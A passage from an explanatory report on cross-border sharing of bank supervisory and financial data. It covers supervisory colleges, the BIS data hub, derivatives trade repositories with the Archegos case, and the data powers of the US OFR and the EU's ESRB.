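Supervisors' power over licences gives them stronger leverage. A country should be satisfied with a foreign bank's home supervision before letting it operate, according to *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), the US General Accounting Office's review of the Committee's early work. The 1983 Concordat advises a host to discourage or forbid a foreign bank whose home supervision is inadequate. Where the host's supervision is inadequate, it advises the home supervisor to extend its own supervision or discourage the bank from staying. A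 government that blocks the flow of information may therefore cause its own banks to lose business abroad.

A binding treaty would probably take years to agree and might commit its parties to less. The Committee warns that even an MoU can be so detailed that it limits what supervisors feel able to tell each other.

But the hope of future cooperation motivates supervisors least when a large bank is about to fail. A home supervisor facing a national emergency may care more about the next few days than about what a foreign colleague will send next year. It also has less reason to cooperate if the bank will soon cease to exist. MoUs are therefore likely to work better for routine supervision than in a crisis.

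### Why do securities regulators use one agreement for everyone?

Securities regulators oversee share trading and other financial markets. Since 2002 they have used a single multilateral MoU, run by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which more than 120 authorities have signed. If each pair of authorities needed a separate agreement, 120 authorities would need 7,140 of them.

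An applicant must first show that its national law lets it do what the agreement requires. It answers detailed questions about its powers, such as whether it can obtain bank records and identify the person who really owns an account. Representatives of existing signatories examine the answers and the underlying law, and an applicant that falls short cannot become a full signatory until it fixes the problem. IOSCO used to keep a separate list of authorities that had committed to seeking the powers they lacked. This gave governments a reason to change their secrecy laws, since other countries could see who had not yet qualified.

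The agreement is not legally binding either, but it states when a signatory may refuse to help. For example, a signatory may refuse if helping would break its own law or harm an essential national interest, or if it has already begun criminal proceedings over the same facts against the same people.

Bank supervisors have the Basel Committee's shared list of clauses, but usually judge one another's secrecy rules pair by pair or college by college. A common entrance test could save them work, but it would not solve every problem, because bank supervisors and securities regulators usually want different things. A securities regulator often asks for records of past trades to use as evidence in an enforcement case, while a bank supervisor may want a colleague's frank opinion of a bank that is still open. It is easier for the law to make an authority hand over account records than to make an official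 volunteer concerns about a bank.

### What did supervisors say about colleges in 2017?

The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) surveyed home and host supervisors on how well colleges worked. Most answers were positive. Supervisors said sharing had improved since 2015 and they generally received suitable information. Members of core colleges received the most information, followed by those in regional or EU colleges, and then those in universal colleges. Colleges at every level rarely discussed banks' pay practices.

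Home supervisors were more likely than hosts to "strongly agree" that the amount and type of information shared was satisfactory, while hosts more often chose "agree". The gap is modest, but home supervisors were partly rating their own work. Hosts also wanted clearer explanations of why a college would accept or exclude them, and of how much their contributions affected the assessment of the group.

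The report found that legal limits on sharing persisted, "real or perceived". A perceived limit can do as much harm as a real one, because an official who is unsure whether the law allows a disclosure can avoid trouble by sending nothing. Supervisors hesitated when a request came without a clear reason, and vague requests led to delays. They also said one of the main constraints was that MoUs are not enforceable.

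The answers on crisis preparation were less encouraging. Most hosts thought they had useful information to offer, but most rated their own contribution to these discussions as "limited" or none. Hosts that attended once every two years or less rated colleges lower than those that attended every year. They were also least satisfied with home supervisors that ran a college but no crisis management group. Home supervisors that ran both usually lacked formal rules for passing information between the two, and many complained of staff shortages.

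The survey measured supervisors' opinions of an arrangement they run themselves, not whether warnings about particular banks arrived in time to be useful. Bank failures provide firmer evidence on timeliness, though there are fewer of them.

### What Landsbanki's foreign supervisors could not check

Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three large banks, began offering online savings accounts under the name Icesave in Britain in 2006 and in the Netherlands in May 2008. It took the deposits through branches. Under European rules, as under the Concordat, the home supervisor in Iceland was mainly responsible for overseeing the solvency of these branches. When the bank failed in October 2008, more than 400,000 savers in the two countries could not withdraw their money.

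In 2010, a Special Investigation Commission set up by Iceland's parliament reported that the three banks had lent heavily to their own main owners and had financed purchases of their own shares, which made their capital look stronger than it was. The Icelandic supervisor lacked the staff and the firmness to keep up with them, and its opinion of Landsbanki was too favourable. A college could have spread that opinion more widely, but Dutch and British supervisors needed a way to test it.

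The British supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, became worried during 2008. It pressed Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, over which it would have had much more power, but the bank failed first. Adair Turner, the authority's chairman, concluded in his 2009 review that Europe could not safely let banks branch freely across borders while their home countries supervised them and deposit insurance remained purely national. His agency had an interest in blaming the rules, but the case supports him. Better information would have helped the British earlier in 2008, but by the autumn they also needed the power to act on it.

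Colleges have not removed this difficulty. The Basel Committee observed in 2017 that supervisors hosting smaller operations, such as foreign branches, often found it hardest to prepare for a crisis.

### Who was in the room for Credit Suisse?

Credit Suisse had both a supervisory college and a crisis management group. The authorities also had several months' warning, because customers withdrew well over 100 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. The Swiss authorities worked closely with their British and American counterparts in the core of the crisis group and had a resolution plan ready by March 2023. On 19 March they chose instead to arrange a takeover by UBS, the other large Swiss bank.

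The FSB reviewed the Credit Suisse episode in October 2023. It judged the preparation among core members useful but called for better communication with authorities outside the core. The tiered system had worked much as its designers intended, and host supervisors in the core were far better prepared than Landsbanki's had been. But a host supervisor outside the core could still have to oversee a Credit Suisse office and answer worried customers without having taken part in the planning.

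The takeover also left untested the hardest promise in the resolution plan, that foreign authorities would let Switzerland impose losses on investors in their markets and would not seize local assets. These authorities had prepared to cooperate, but nobody can be sure that all of them would have done so under pressure. The FSB's favourable verdict on the parts of the system that were never used calls for some caution, because the FSB had helped to design that system.

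Secrecy also caused trouble inside Switzerland. In December 2024 a parliamentary inquiry criticised Ueli Maurer, the finance minister until the end of 2022, for telling his cabinet colleagues too little about the bank's condition in autumn 2022, partly out of fear of leaks.

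## How did governments find and fill gaps in the data on systemic risk?

The members of a supervisory college may know one banking group well and still miss a borrower that owes money to several other groups. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments tried to identify the information of this kind that their authorities had lacked and start collecting it. Their programme, the G20 Data Gaps Initiative, is now in its third phase. Most of it concerns statistics that countries publish, but its most sensitive product is the International Data Hub at the BIS, where supervisors pool confidential figures on some of the world's largest banks.

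### A list of gaps, with owners and deadlines

In April 2009 a G20 working group asked the IMF and the FSB to find out what information was missing and how to get it. That July the two bodies brought officials from national authorities and international agencies to Washington and asked them which gaps had mattered most before the crisis, according to the IMF's *Summary of Key Points Made at the Users Conference*. Their October report, *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009), contained 20 recommendations, which G20 finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed the next month.

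Recommendation 9 is a good example of the procedure. The FSB was to bring together supervisors, central banks and international institutions, consult the IMF, and draft a common reporting form for the largest financial institutions by the end of 2010. It released a draft for public comment in October 2011, ten months after the deadline. The ministers also wanted an action plan, with a timetable, for every outstanding recommendation by June 2010, and the FSB published it that May in *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2010). Since then the IMF and FSB have reported on progress about once a year, and the reports are publicly available through the IMF's *G20 DGI Progress Reports and Other Documents*.

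Nobody can force a country to close a gap. The main pressure comes from the annual report, where finance ministers can see which countries have fallen behind. This works only if there is a clear test of when a gap has closed, but the IMF and FSB did not set benchmarks until September 2014, five years after the first list. As late as 2019, the published table of each country's progress relied on countries' self-assessments.

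### What did each phase add?

The first phase ran until September 2015. It mostly produced definitions and methods, and it also improved some existing statistics. Its final report claimed "substantial completion" of the 20 recommendations.

The second phase had 20 recommendations of its own and aimed to get countries to produce the figures regularly and on time. It ended in December 2021, and the FSB and the IMF announced its completion in June 2022 (FSB, 2022). However, the trade publication A-Team Insight's *FSB and IMF Report on G20 Data Gaps Initiative* had already noted that some recommendations would miss the 2021 deadline.

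Several countries were still working to fill the gaps in August 2025, according to the latest progress report, the IMF's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2025). China had a framework for reporting its banks' worldwide lending to the BIS, but the quality of its data did not yet meet the standard. South Africa reported no progress on the same statistics. China's gap matters more than most because several of the world's largest banks are headquartered there.

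France was still preparing to exchange data on securities financing transactions. These are mostly short-term deals in which a firm borrows cash against bonds or shares, or lends the securities themselves. Many firms lost access to this kind of funding in the crisis. The FSB's own review of the G20 reforms still counted collecting and sharing these data among the key gaps, according to the summary in Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025). So when the end of the programme was announced in 2022, some gaps were still open.

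The third phase began in earnest in 2023 and should end in 2027. Seven of its 14 recommendations concern climate and energy, three concern digital finance, and two concern the distribution of household income and wealth. The last two aim to give statisticians better access to private and administrative data and to encourage data sharing. Little of this would help a supervisor find out who would lose money if a large bank failed, though governments may have good reasons to want it.

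The 2025 report gives the status of the first 12 recommendations in 25 economies, which makes 300 entries:

- 38 gaps (about 13%) had closed
- 187 had work under way or planned
- 70 were not an immediate priority
- 5 did not matter for the economy concerned

More than half of the economies had closed the gap on energy accounts, but none had yet closed the gap on any of five other recommendations, including the one on digital money. The 70 entries in the third group are more worrying than they sound, because a government that gives this answer accepts that effective policy needs the data but says it cannot spare the resources.

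The grading has become somewhat stricter. The 2025 report moved South Korea and the European Union from "closed" back to "being addressed" on household income because they did not publish their results within 18 months. But the agencies that run the initiative are considering a rule that could close a recommendation once every economy that committed to a target has published data at least once, even if other economies never made a commitment.

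Some governments also struggle to get data from their own institutions. They told the IMF that statistical offices, central banks and other agencies needed to coordinate better, and that in some cases the memoranda needed for data access were still unfinished.

### Why were national totals not enough?

Before the crisis the BIS already published figures on international bank lending, such as the total that one country's banks had lent to borrowers in another. These totals don't show how much each bank has lent. Suppose ten French banks have lent Italian companies €100 billion between them. If each has lent €10 billion, a crisis in Italy might be manageable for all of them, but if one has lent €80 billion, the same crisis could destroy it.

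Supervisors began collecting more detailed figures in the middle of the crisis. From late 2008, a group of senior supervisors from the home countries of the largest international banks gathered data on each bank's 20 largest exposures to other banks, to other financial firms and to ordinary companies. The new hub at the BIS took over the project in March 2013 and replaced it with a report on each bank's top 50 counterparties, the firms on the other side of its deals. This history comes from *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*, a 2017 conference paper by Bruno Tissot of the BIS and Evrim Bese Goksu of the IMF.

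### What do the largest banks report?

Recommendation 9 led to a form called the common data template for G-SIBs. Each bank fills it in for its whole group worldwide and sends it to its home supervisor, which passes the data to the hub. Hub staff combine the figures from all the banks and send reports back to the supervisors.

The template has two main kinds of data. The first covers a bank's dealings with named firms, such as how much Bank X has lent to Fund Y, and can reveal direct links between firms. The second covers its dealings with a whole country, sector or market, such as its lending to Spanish property companies, and can reveal that many banks are exposed to the same risk.

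The FSB's *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011), the consultation paper on the template, proposed to introduce it in three stages.

| Stage | What banks report | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Largest exposures to named firms, plus the country and sector figures that banks already prepared for BIS statistics | End of 2012 | Began in March 2013 |
| Funding | The largest providers of money to each bank | End of 2013 | Began in 2014 |
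| Balance sheet | Assets and liabilities by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity | End of 2014 | Go-ahead in 2015, with data expected after mid-2017 |

The funding stage matters because a bank can fail when its lenders stop lending, even if its borrowers are still repaying their loans. After Lehman's bankruptcy, investors pulled their money out of the Reserve Primary Fund, an American fund that had made short-term loans to Lehman. The FSB wanted supervisors to be able to identify in advance which banks would suffer most if such a fund had to stop lending to them.

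The third stage was the most demanding and fell furthest behind schedule. But by October 2023 the hub held balance sheet data, according to an OCC speech (2023).

The hub does not cover every G-SIB. In 2017 some banks on the official list were headquartered in countries that did not take part. A few banks that were important mainly in their home countries did report. The second phase of the initiative also asked the FSB to look into a similar template for other financial firms, starting with insurers. No insurer had joined by 2017, and in 2022 the FSB stopped naming globally important insurers. The BIS still describes the hub's data as bank data.

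### Three tolerable loans to one fund

An example with invented numbers shows what pooling can add. A hedge fund, which is a private investment fund that often borrows to make larger bets, borrows from banks in the Netherlands, Canada and Japan. It spends all the money on one kind of mortgage bond and pledges the bonds to the banks as collateral. Each country allows a bank to lend up to 25% of the bank's capital to a single borrower.

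| Lender | Bank's capital | Loan to the fund | Loan as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch bank | $20 billion | $4 billion | 20% |
| Canadian bank | $25 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| Japanese bank | $30 billion | $6 billion | 20% |
| All three | $75 billion | $15 billion | 20% |

All three loans are within the limit. Even after pooling, supervisors could not spot the risk from the last column, because it is 20% in every row. They would have to look at the $15 billion, which none of them could see alone.

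The fund has added $1 billion of its own money, so it owns $16 billion of bonds. Buyers will normally take about $7 billion of these bonds in a week without much change in price. Each supervisor can therefore reasonably expect its own bank to get its money back by selling the pledged bonds if the fund fails.

But a fall of just over 6% in the bond price wipes out the fund's own money, and then all three banks try to sell at once. They put $16 billion of bonds on a market that can absorb $7 billion. If the price halves, they recover $8 billion of the $15 billion they lent. Each bank loses about 9% of its capital in a week.

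A supervisor with the pooled table could have acted earlier, for instance by asking its bank to demand more security or reduce the loan. But it would first have had to find out what the fund had bought, because the table lists loans and not the borrower's investments. In 2011, the FSB's ten sample questions for the template included whether large banks were building up exposures to the same borrower, as they had with AIG and Lehman.

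The real hub could still miss such a fund. If the fund were only the sixtieth-largest counterparty at each bank, it would not appear in a report on the top 50. Lenders outside the hub would not show up either. A fund could also borrow through several companies with different names, so the FSB hoped to use a new worldwide system that gives each company a unique code.

### Who may read the hub's reports?

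A governance group of senior officials from the participating supervisors oversees the hub. Its members operate under a multilateral MoU, and the countries assessed one another's confidentiality rules before joining. The securities regulators' agreement has a similar entrance test but far more members.

The BIS says the confidential reports go to designated staff at the supervisors in the banks' home countries. A country that hosts many foreign banks but is home to none of the reporting banks therefore has no direct access. Its supervisor has to rely on supervisory colleges and on what home supervisors choose to share.

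The IMF and the FSB had promoted the project, and one of its main original aims was to share data with them. But when the hub opened in 2013, its reports could go only to participating supervisors. By 2017 the governance group had agreed to give some information to the IMF, the FSB and the BIS, although the parties were still settling the details.

Today, selected international institutions occasionally receive special reports, if all the participating authorities approve. The reports contain only aggregate figures, and named staff may use them for policy work. The OCC's 2023 speech lists the BIS, the IMF and the FSB as recipients. Although the BIS houses the hub, the rest of the BIS receives only the aggregates.

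In the example, the IMF might learn that large banks had lent a growing amount to hedge funds, which would help it spot a trend. But it would not learn which banks had made the loans, and might not learn that most of the money had gone to one fund, so it could not decide which bank needs attention. Because approval must be unanimous, one cautious authority can also block a report that all the others want to share.

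### What did the banks object to?

Two trade associations for large financial firms, GFMA and the Institute of International Finance, responded to the FSB's proposal by asking for formal principles for collecting information, an industry advisory group, a trial period, clearer rules on use and confidentiality, and perhaps a permanent board to oversee international data projects. Banks had an obvious interest in reporting less, but their concern about confidentiality was reasonable because a leaked list of a bank's largest lenders could start a run.

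The FSB tried to limit the cost to banks by using existing figures where it could. In the first stage, banks did not have to prepare any new country or sector figures. The consultation paper asked banks to rate the cost of the main proposals from 1 to 5, and the FSB held a workshop with the industry in Basel in May 2012. The FSB also considered asking for some data only when supervisors needed them. It argued that a well-run bank should be able to add up its exposures across the whole group anyway, for its own protection. Lehman's collapse gave some support to this argument, since many firms then had to work out quickly how much Lehman owed them.

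The closed membership, the MoU and the checks on secrecy laws addressed much of the concern about confidentiality. The supervisors also controlled access within their own institutions. The governance group partly met the request for a permanent board, but it oversees only the hub and its members are all supervisors.

These measures protect third parties less. The hedge fund in the example never agreed to appear in the table, and its own regulator may have no say in who sees the table. Tissot and Bese Goksu list this among the difficulties of sharing such detailed data. Countries also disagree about what needs protection. In 2017, much of the country and sector data on American banks was already public, while other countries kept the same kind of figures secret.

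### What do central bank statisticians recommend?

The Irving Fisher Committee, a forum of central bank statisticians linked to the BIS, studied how authorities share banking data. The Irving Fisher Committee's *Data-sharing* (2015) recommends six practices:

1. Make a catalogue of the data that already exist, discuss their possible uses with everyone concerned, and get support from the top.
2. Give the sharing a clear basis in law. Informal sharing can leave some agencies knowing less than others, which could be disastrous in a crisis.
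3. Cooperate at every level, including between departments of the same institution and with the banks that report.
4. Collect detailed data to common standards, so that several users can work from the same source.
5. Protect confidential data with secure systems, written procedures and checks on who has access.
6. Set out the rules in an MoU or a similar agreement.

The advice is mainly about supervisors and statisticians within one country, and some of it is harder to follow across borders. A parliament can pass a law requiring two national agencies to share a database, but the hub has to rely on an MoU.

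The Committee also regarded removing names from data as a fallback, partly because of the cost. The IMF and the FSB normally work with aggregate figures, possibly because supervisors would not take part otherwise. Tissot and Bese Goksu describe sharing as a gradual process of building trust, in which members agree to each step only after the previous one has succeeded. They also say the G20's explicit request provided the political push to start.

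### Has a hub report ever changed a decision?

There is very little public evidence that it has. The best account of the hub's use is a speech that Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, gave at its tenth-anniversary conference on 3 October 2023 (Mondo Visione, *US Acting Comptroller Of The Currency Discusses Vital Work*, 2023). Hsu said that the hub sends supervisors reports based on monthly and quarterly data and has studied specific topics for them. These included exposure to derivatives, the security that traders must post against losses, and mismatches between the currencies in which banks borrow and lend.

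According to FedFin's *Hsu Notes Benefits of International Data Hub, Warns of Nonbank Risks*, Hsu also said that the hub gives authorities a view across banks that is difficult to get elsewhere. This is plausible, but speakers at an anniversary conference are unlikely to criticize the hub, and a list of topics does not show whether any supervisor made a bank reduce a loan or raise more capital because of it.

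The lack of public examples doesn't prove the hub is useless. If a report had led three supervisors to act on a fund like the one in the example, the public might never have heard of the fund.

When the FSB proposed the template in 2011, it wrote that nobody could know whether better data would have changed what authorities did in the crisis, though it was sure that the lack of data had held them back. The hub has now been running for more than 13 years, so its members should be able to say more. They could publish, after a delay of a few years, how often a report had led a supervisor to question a bank, without naming the bank.

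## Why could regulators not see each other's derivatives data?

The G20 governments wanted a record of every privately negotiated derivatives trade. They got most of the records, but these were spread across about twenty separate registries, and for years the law often stopped a regulator in one country from reading a registry in another. The records were also hard to combine because countries described the same trades in different ways.

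### From one promise to twenty registries

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's share price. In a swap, a common type, two parties agree to exchange payments over time. Many derivatives are over-the-counter (OTC), meaning the parties agree the terms privately rather than on an exchange. Before 2008 supervisors had no full list of these contracts, so they learned very late how many banks depended on AIG.

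At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all OTC derivatives to trade repositories, central registries of trades for use by authorities. They hoped to make the market more transparent, reduce systemic risk and catch abuses such as insider trading.

The industry first tried to keep the number of repositories small. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association, invited bids to run a single repository for each type of derivative. But competition and national rules increased the number, according to the FSB's 2015 peer review of its members, *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting*. By September 2015 there were 20 authorised repositories. Seven jurisdictions, including Hong Kong, India and Russia, did not let firms meet their domestic reporting duty by reporting to a foreign repository.

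Limits on access probably made this worse, because a regulator that cannot read a foreign repository has good reason to insist that its banks report to a local one instead.

### The names that banks left out

Some information never reached a repository. Suppose an Australian bank sells a swap to a client in a country with strict bank secrecy. Australian rules require the bank to report the client's name, but the client's country may forbid the bank from revealing it. Some countries have blocking laws, which restrict disclosure to outsiders, and others have privacy laws that require the client's consent.

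Regulators in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong and Singapore let firms "mask" such clients, which means reporting the trade without fully identifying the other party. So did the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees most American swaps. Some of these regulators relied mainly on the firms' word that a legal barrier existed.

Masking hid the client even from the regulator that collected the report. The regulator could see that somebody owed the Australian bank $50 million, but not who. If the same client owed money to four banks, the four trades could look unrelated.

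A country could solve the problem by changing its law. France dropped its requirement for client consent in December 2016, and Singapore did so for domestic reports in October 2018. A country could also allow standing consent, which a client gives once for all future trades. In 2015 the FSB's members agreed to remove the barriers by June 2018 and to end masking of new trades by the end of 2018. Nine months after the agreement, the FSB (2016) found that in some cases members still had no concrete plans.

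The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) counted only three of its 25 member jurisdictions with unresolved barriers to full reporting:

- In Mexico, secrecy rules blocked some reports even if the client agreed.
- In Saudi Arabia, firms needed the central bank's approval to report to a foreign repository, and the bank had not publicly said it would give it.
- In China, the authorities said there was no barrier, but some firms disagreed.

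This count depends on a generous definition, because the FSB treated a barrier as solved if clients could give standing consent, whether or not they did. ISDA objected that the need for consent was itself a barrier. It had an interest in objecting, since its members had to do the paperwork, but the objection was reasonable because a client that has stopped trading with a bank gains nothing by signing. Firms also told the FSB that they could not get consent from governments and sovereign wealth funds.

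Masked trades were usually 5% or less of the total by number, but reached 11% for equity derivatives at one repository. These figures are doubtful. EU authorities reported no masking because EU law forbids it, yet firms said they masked names in their EU reports because of laws in 54 jurisdictions. The FSB also found firms masking clients from many countries for which no regulator had permitted it. It asked them to explain this, with "limited success".

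### Who would pay if somebody sued?

In the United States, the obstacle was a rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. An authority that wanted direct access to an American repository generally had to indemnify the repository and its regulator, which meant promising to cover their costs if the data it received led to a lawsuit. Few public authorities can make such an open-ended promise, and several told the FSB that they would find it very difficult. In 2015, no foreign authority had access to the data that firms reported to these repositories under American rules.

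The rule also applied to other American agencies, and it affected Canada because all of Canada's repositories were in the United States. The Ontario Securities Commission, which regulated these repositories on the Canadian side, could see data on Canadian trades directly. The Bank of Canada, which monitors the stability of the country's financial system, could not see the data directly without giving the indemnity. It might have been able to get the data through the provincial regulators, but nobody had tested this.

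Congress repealed the requirement on 4 December 2015. The two American market regulators then had to set new terms for access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees swaps on individual companies' shares, made access conditional on an MoU or similar arrangement to protect confidentiality. The CFTC did not publish its final rule until 12 June 2018.

### The treaty that nobody sought

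The European Union treated foreign authorities differently depending on whether their country had its own repository. An authority from a country without one needed only an MoU with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. Australia's securities regulator and central bank both signed such MoUs.

A country that did have a repository also needed an international agreement with the EU to get direct access. This condition shut out the United States, which had some of the most important data to offer in return. American officials told the FSB that such an agreement would count as a treaty under US law, and that they might have no authority to negotiate one. By 2018 nobody had sought direct access on these terms.

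The European Commission proposed in May 2017 to replace the agreement with a decision of its own, and the EU adopted the change in 2019. The Commission must now be satisfied that the other country guarantees equivalent secrecy and gives EU authorities direct access to its repositories. This is simpler than a treaty, but a foreign regulator still has to wait for the Commission's decision and then sign an MoU.

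### Did anyone use the new rights?

In 2015 ten jurisdictions had no legal framework for giving foreign authorities direct access to their derivatives data, and no specific plan to create one. Many of them offered indirect access, in which the local regulator passes on data when asked, but none had yet received a request.

By September 2018, twelve jurisdictions had eased or were easing access to derivatives data for foreign authorities or for other domestic ones. The FSB judged that every member except China had a suitable legal framework, but it counted indirect access as sufficient even though it preferred direct access. In nine countries and the EU, foreign authorities still had only indirect access or faced very demanding conditions.

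The repositories' answers suggest that legal rights of access seldom led to a working connection. Among those that said foreign authorities could have access, only a minority had given it directly, and some said no foreign authority had started the process. One repository said it could connect a non-EU regulator within weeks once the agreements were in place.

Foreign regulators may have needed the data less than the G20 had assumed. They may also have thought it too messy to justify a long negotiation, and the FSB's findings on data quality partly support this explanation.

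### Why the records did not add up

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in Singapore agree a swap on $100 million, and each reports it to a trade repository in its own jurisdiction. Anyone who adds up the two repositories' totals will count $200 million, unless they can tell that both reports describe the same trade.

Combining derivatives data from different repositories requires shared codes: the Legal Entity Identifier for each firm, the Unique Transaction Identifier for each trade, and the Unique Product Identifier for each kind of contract. In 2015 only the Legal Entity Identifier was in use worldwide, and 15 FSB members required or suggested it in derivatives reports. Repositories also held dates in different formats and accepted reports with empty fields.

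Countries also had different rules for reporting trades that went through a clearing house. A clearing house steps between the two parties and guarantees payment, so one contract becomes two. Some countries told firms to report this as a change to the old trade, while others told them to report that the old trade had ended and new ones had begun.

These problems would have remained even without the legal barriers. Some of those barriers also made the technical work harder, because masking a name removes one of the best clues that two reports match.

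The FSB found in 2015 that the newer repositories' data were not yet good enough to map who owed what to whom across the market. One authority, which the FSB did not name, had better records with detailed information on counterparties, and used them to estimate how losses might spread from one institution to another.

The FSB's draft *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) had already set out three models for combining data from the world's repositories.

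| Model | Where the trade records are kept | Who removes duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Central database | In one new facility, which collects them from the repositories | The facility |
| Central index | In the repositories, with a shared catalogue to find them | The operator of the index |
| Do it yourself | In the repositories | Each authority that wants the data |

When the FSB released its final study that September, it said that either central model was "highly preferable" to the third (FSB, 2014). But only the third was available, and it could meet only part of authorities' needs. By then, 25 repositories were operating or planned in 11 jurisdictions.

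The Futures and Options Association, an industry group, had called the exercise premature until the FSB defined the purpose of combining the data, according to The OTC Space's *Feedback to The FSB on Their Data Aggregation Consultation*. The draft did list purposes, but they required very different systems. An authority looking for market abuse usually needs only local data, while one assessing systemic risk needs data from nearly every repository. The FSB admitted that it could not estimate the cost because much of the project was still undecided.

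The FSB chose to settle the codes and legal changes before deciding on a global system. The codes alone took about a decade. There was still no global system when Archegos collapsed in 2021, and the United States, the EU and Britain only began to require the product code in 2024.

### What could anyone see of Archegos?

Archegos Capital Management was a New York family office, a firm that invests one family's money. It belonged to Bill Hwang, whose earlier hedge fund had settled an insider-trading case with the SEC in 2012. Archegos became a family office in 2013 with $500 million in assets, according to *Leverage and derivatives*, a summary of ESMA's later study by the law firm LK Shields. Prosecutors said its positions had reached about $160 billion by March 2021.

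Archegos did this mainly with total return swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any gain on a share, and the client pays a fee and covers any loss. The bank usually buys the share to protect itself, so the bank, not the client, appears as the shareholder. When some of the main shares Archegos had bet on fell in late March, it could not pay what it owed, and the banks sold the shares they were holding. The collapse caused losses of more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and nearly $3 billion at Nomura, a Japanese bank.

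Each bank knew its own contracts with Archegos, but the firm had built similar positions at several banks. According to *Leverage and derivatives*, the ESMA study by Bouveret and Haferkorn, neither the banks nor regulators knew the total. Asking Archegos would not have solved this. A New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024 after hearing evidence that his firm had misled banks about its other positions.

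American reporting rules also had two gaps. Family offices were exempt from the reporting rules for investment funds, and firms did not have to report swaps on single shares to an SEC-registered repository until November 2021, eight months after the collapse. Even full access to American repositories would therefore not have given foreign regulators those swap reports.

European authorities, however, had already collected some information that could have alerted them to the danger, but they had not put it together in time. Bouveret and Haferkorn examined repository data on Archegos's trades with EU counterparties. They found that the data showed its growing exposures and their concentration in a few shares, with warning signs in January 2021. The exposures then rose steeply in February and March, according to Global Custodian's *Archegos collapse caused by synthetic prime brokerage and risk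 management failings*.

The study shows that the data contained a warning, but is weaker evidence that anyone would have spotted it in time. The study started with a known firm, while a supervisor in January 2021 would have had to pick Archegos out of a vast number of records. ESMA also had an interest in showing that the reports it requires are useful.

The EU records covered only part of Archegos's trading. Britain had left the EU's reporting system at the end of 2020, so banks reported trades booked in London to separate British repositories. British regulators later fined Credit Suisse's London companies £87 million over their dealings with Archegos. To see the whole position, an authority would have needed the EU records, the British records, and American reports that did not yet exist.

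## Do bodies that watch systemic risk need their own power to demand data?

After 2008, the United States and the European Union each created a body to watch the whole financial system for dangers that a single regulator could miss, as later happened with Archegos. The US Office of Financial Research (OFR) can order financial companies to hand over data, while the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has to ask other authorities for data they hold. The OFR used its power to fill a gap that a voluntary survey had only partly filled, but this took many years, and the OFR then lost about half its staff.

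### Two routes to a bank's records

Congress created the OFR in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and placed it inside the Treasury. It works for the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of US regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office* sets out how it can get data from a company:

1. The OFR's director, in consultation with FSOC, decides that the office needs reports to judge whether the company, or a market it trades in, threatens US financial stability.
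2. The OFR coordinates with the company's regulators and relies on data they already have whenever possible.
3. If those data are not enough, the OFR can require the company to report. For a regular collection from many firms, it writes a rule.
4. The director can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce the data. The director must first find in writing that the OFR needs the data for its statutory work and that it has coordinated with the company's main regulator.
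5. If the company ignores the subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish a refusal as contempt.

The ESRB, founded in the same year, sits in Frankfurt, and the president of the ECB chairs it. It supervises no firms. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), its route is longer:

1. It checks whether existing European statistics already answer the question.
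2. It asks the EU's agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, normally for totals that do not identify any firm.
3. If they cannot supply the data in time, it asks central banks, national supervisors or statistical offices, and finally the member state itself.
4. If it wants data on a single firm, it must explain why that firm matters to the whole system and why it needs the data in current market conditions. For supervisory data it must also consult the relevant EU agency, which can send the request back for more justification.
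5. Once the ESRB has supplied this, the authority that holds the data must hand them over, provided it has legal access to them.

The agency can therefore delay a request but cannot veto it. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the ECB still found the procedure too restrictive and asked for easier access to data on individual firms. Even a simpler procedure would not give the ESRB data that no authority collects. Some other EU laws help the ESRB get data. The law on derivatives, for example, gives it access to trade repositories.

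### Following the money in private repo

The OFR's largest use of its power to demand data is on repurchase agreements, or repo. A hedge fund with $100 million of US Treasury bonds might sell them to a dealer for $98 million today and promise to buy them back tomorrow for slightly more. In effect, the dealer has lent the fund $98 million overnight. The $2 million difference, called a haircut, protects the dealer if the fund fails and the bonds lose value.

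Much repo passes through a clearing house or a custodian bank that looks after the securities, so regulators can get the records from that firm. "Non-centrally cleared bilateral" repo has no such intermediary, so a fund's total borrowing can stay hidden. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, had 75 repo counterparties. Many of them reportedly did not know how much it had borrowed elsewhere, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024), the rule that finally required firms to report these trades.

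FSOC first called for a permanent repo collection in 2016. The OFR began with the centrally cleared part of the market and adopted a rule for it in 2019. That September, repo rates jumped, and in March 2020 a fall in Treasury prices pushed them up again. Both times, regulators could not see a substantial part of the market.

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) then tried a voluntary survey. Its paper *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data* describes the June 2022 pilot, which collected individual transactions from nine dealers. About three quarters of the Treasury-backed lending in the pilot had no haircut. A dealer may have other trades with the same fund that offset the risk of lending without a haircut. A large share of trading in the pilot also appeared to take place between companies in the same group.

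Data from nine dealers could show how those dealers lent, but not how much a fund had borrowed from other lenders. In January 2023 the OFR proposed a binding rule. It received more than 30 comment letters, most of them supportive, though some firms worried that even published totals might reveal their trading. The OFR promised to publish only anonymised, aggregated or otherwise masked data. It can share the underlying records with FSOC and its member agencies, which cannot pass them on without FSOC's permission.

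| | Pilot, 2022 | Binding rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
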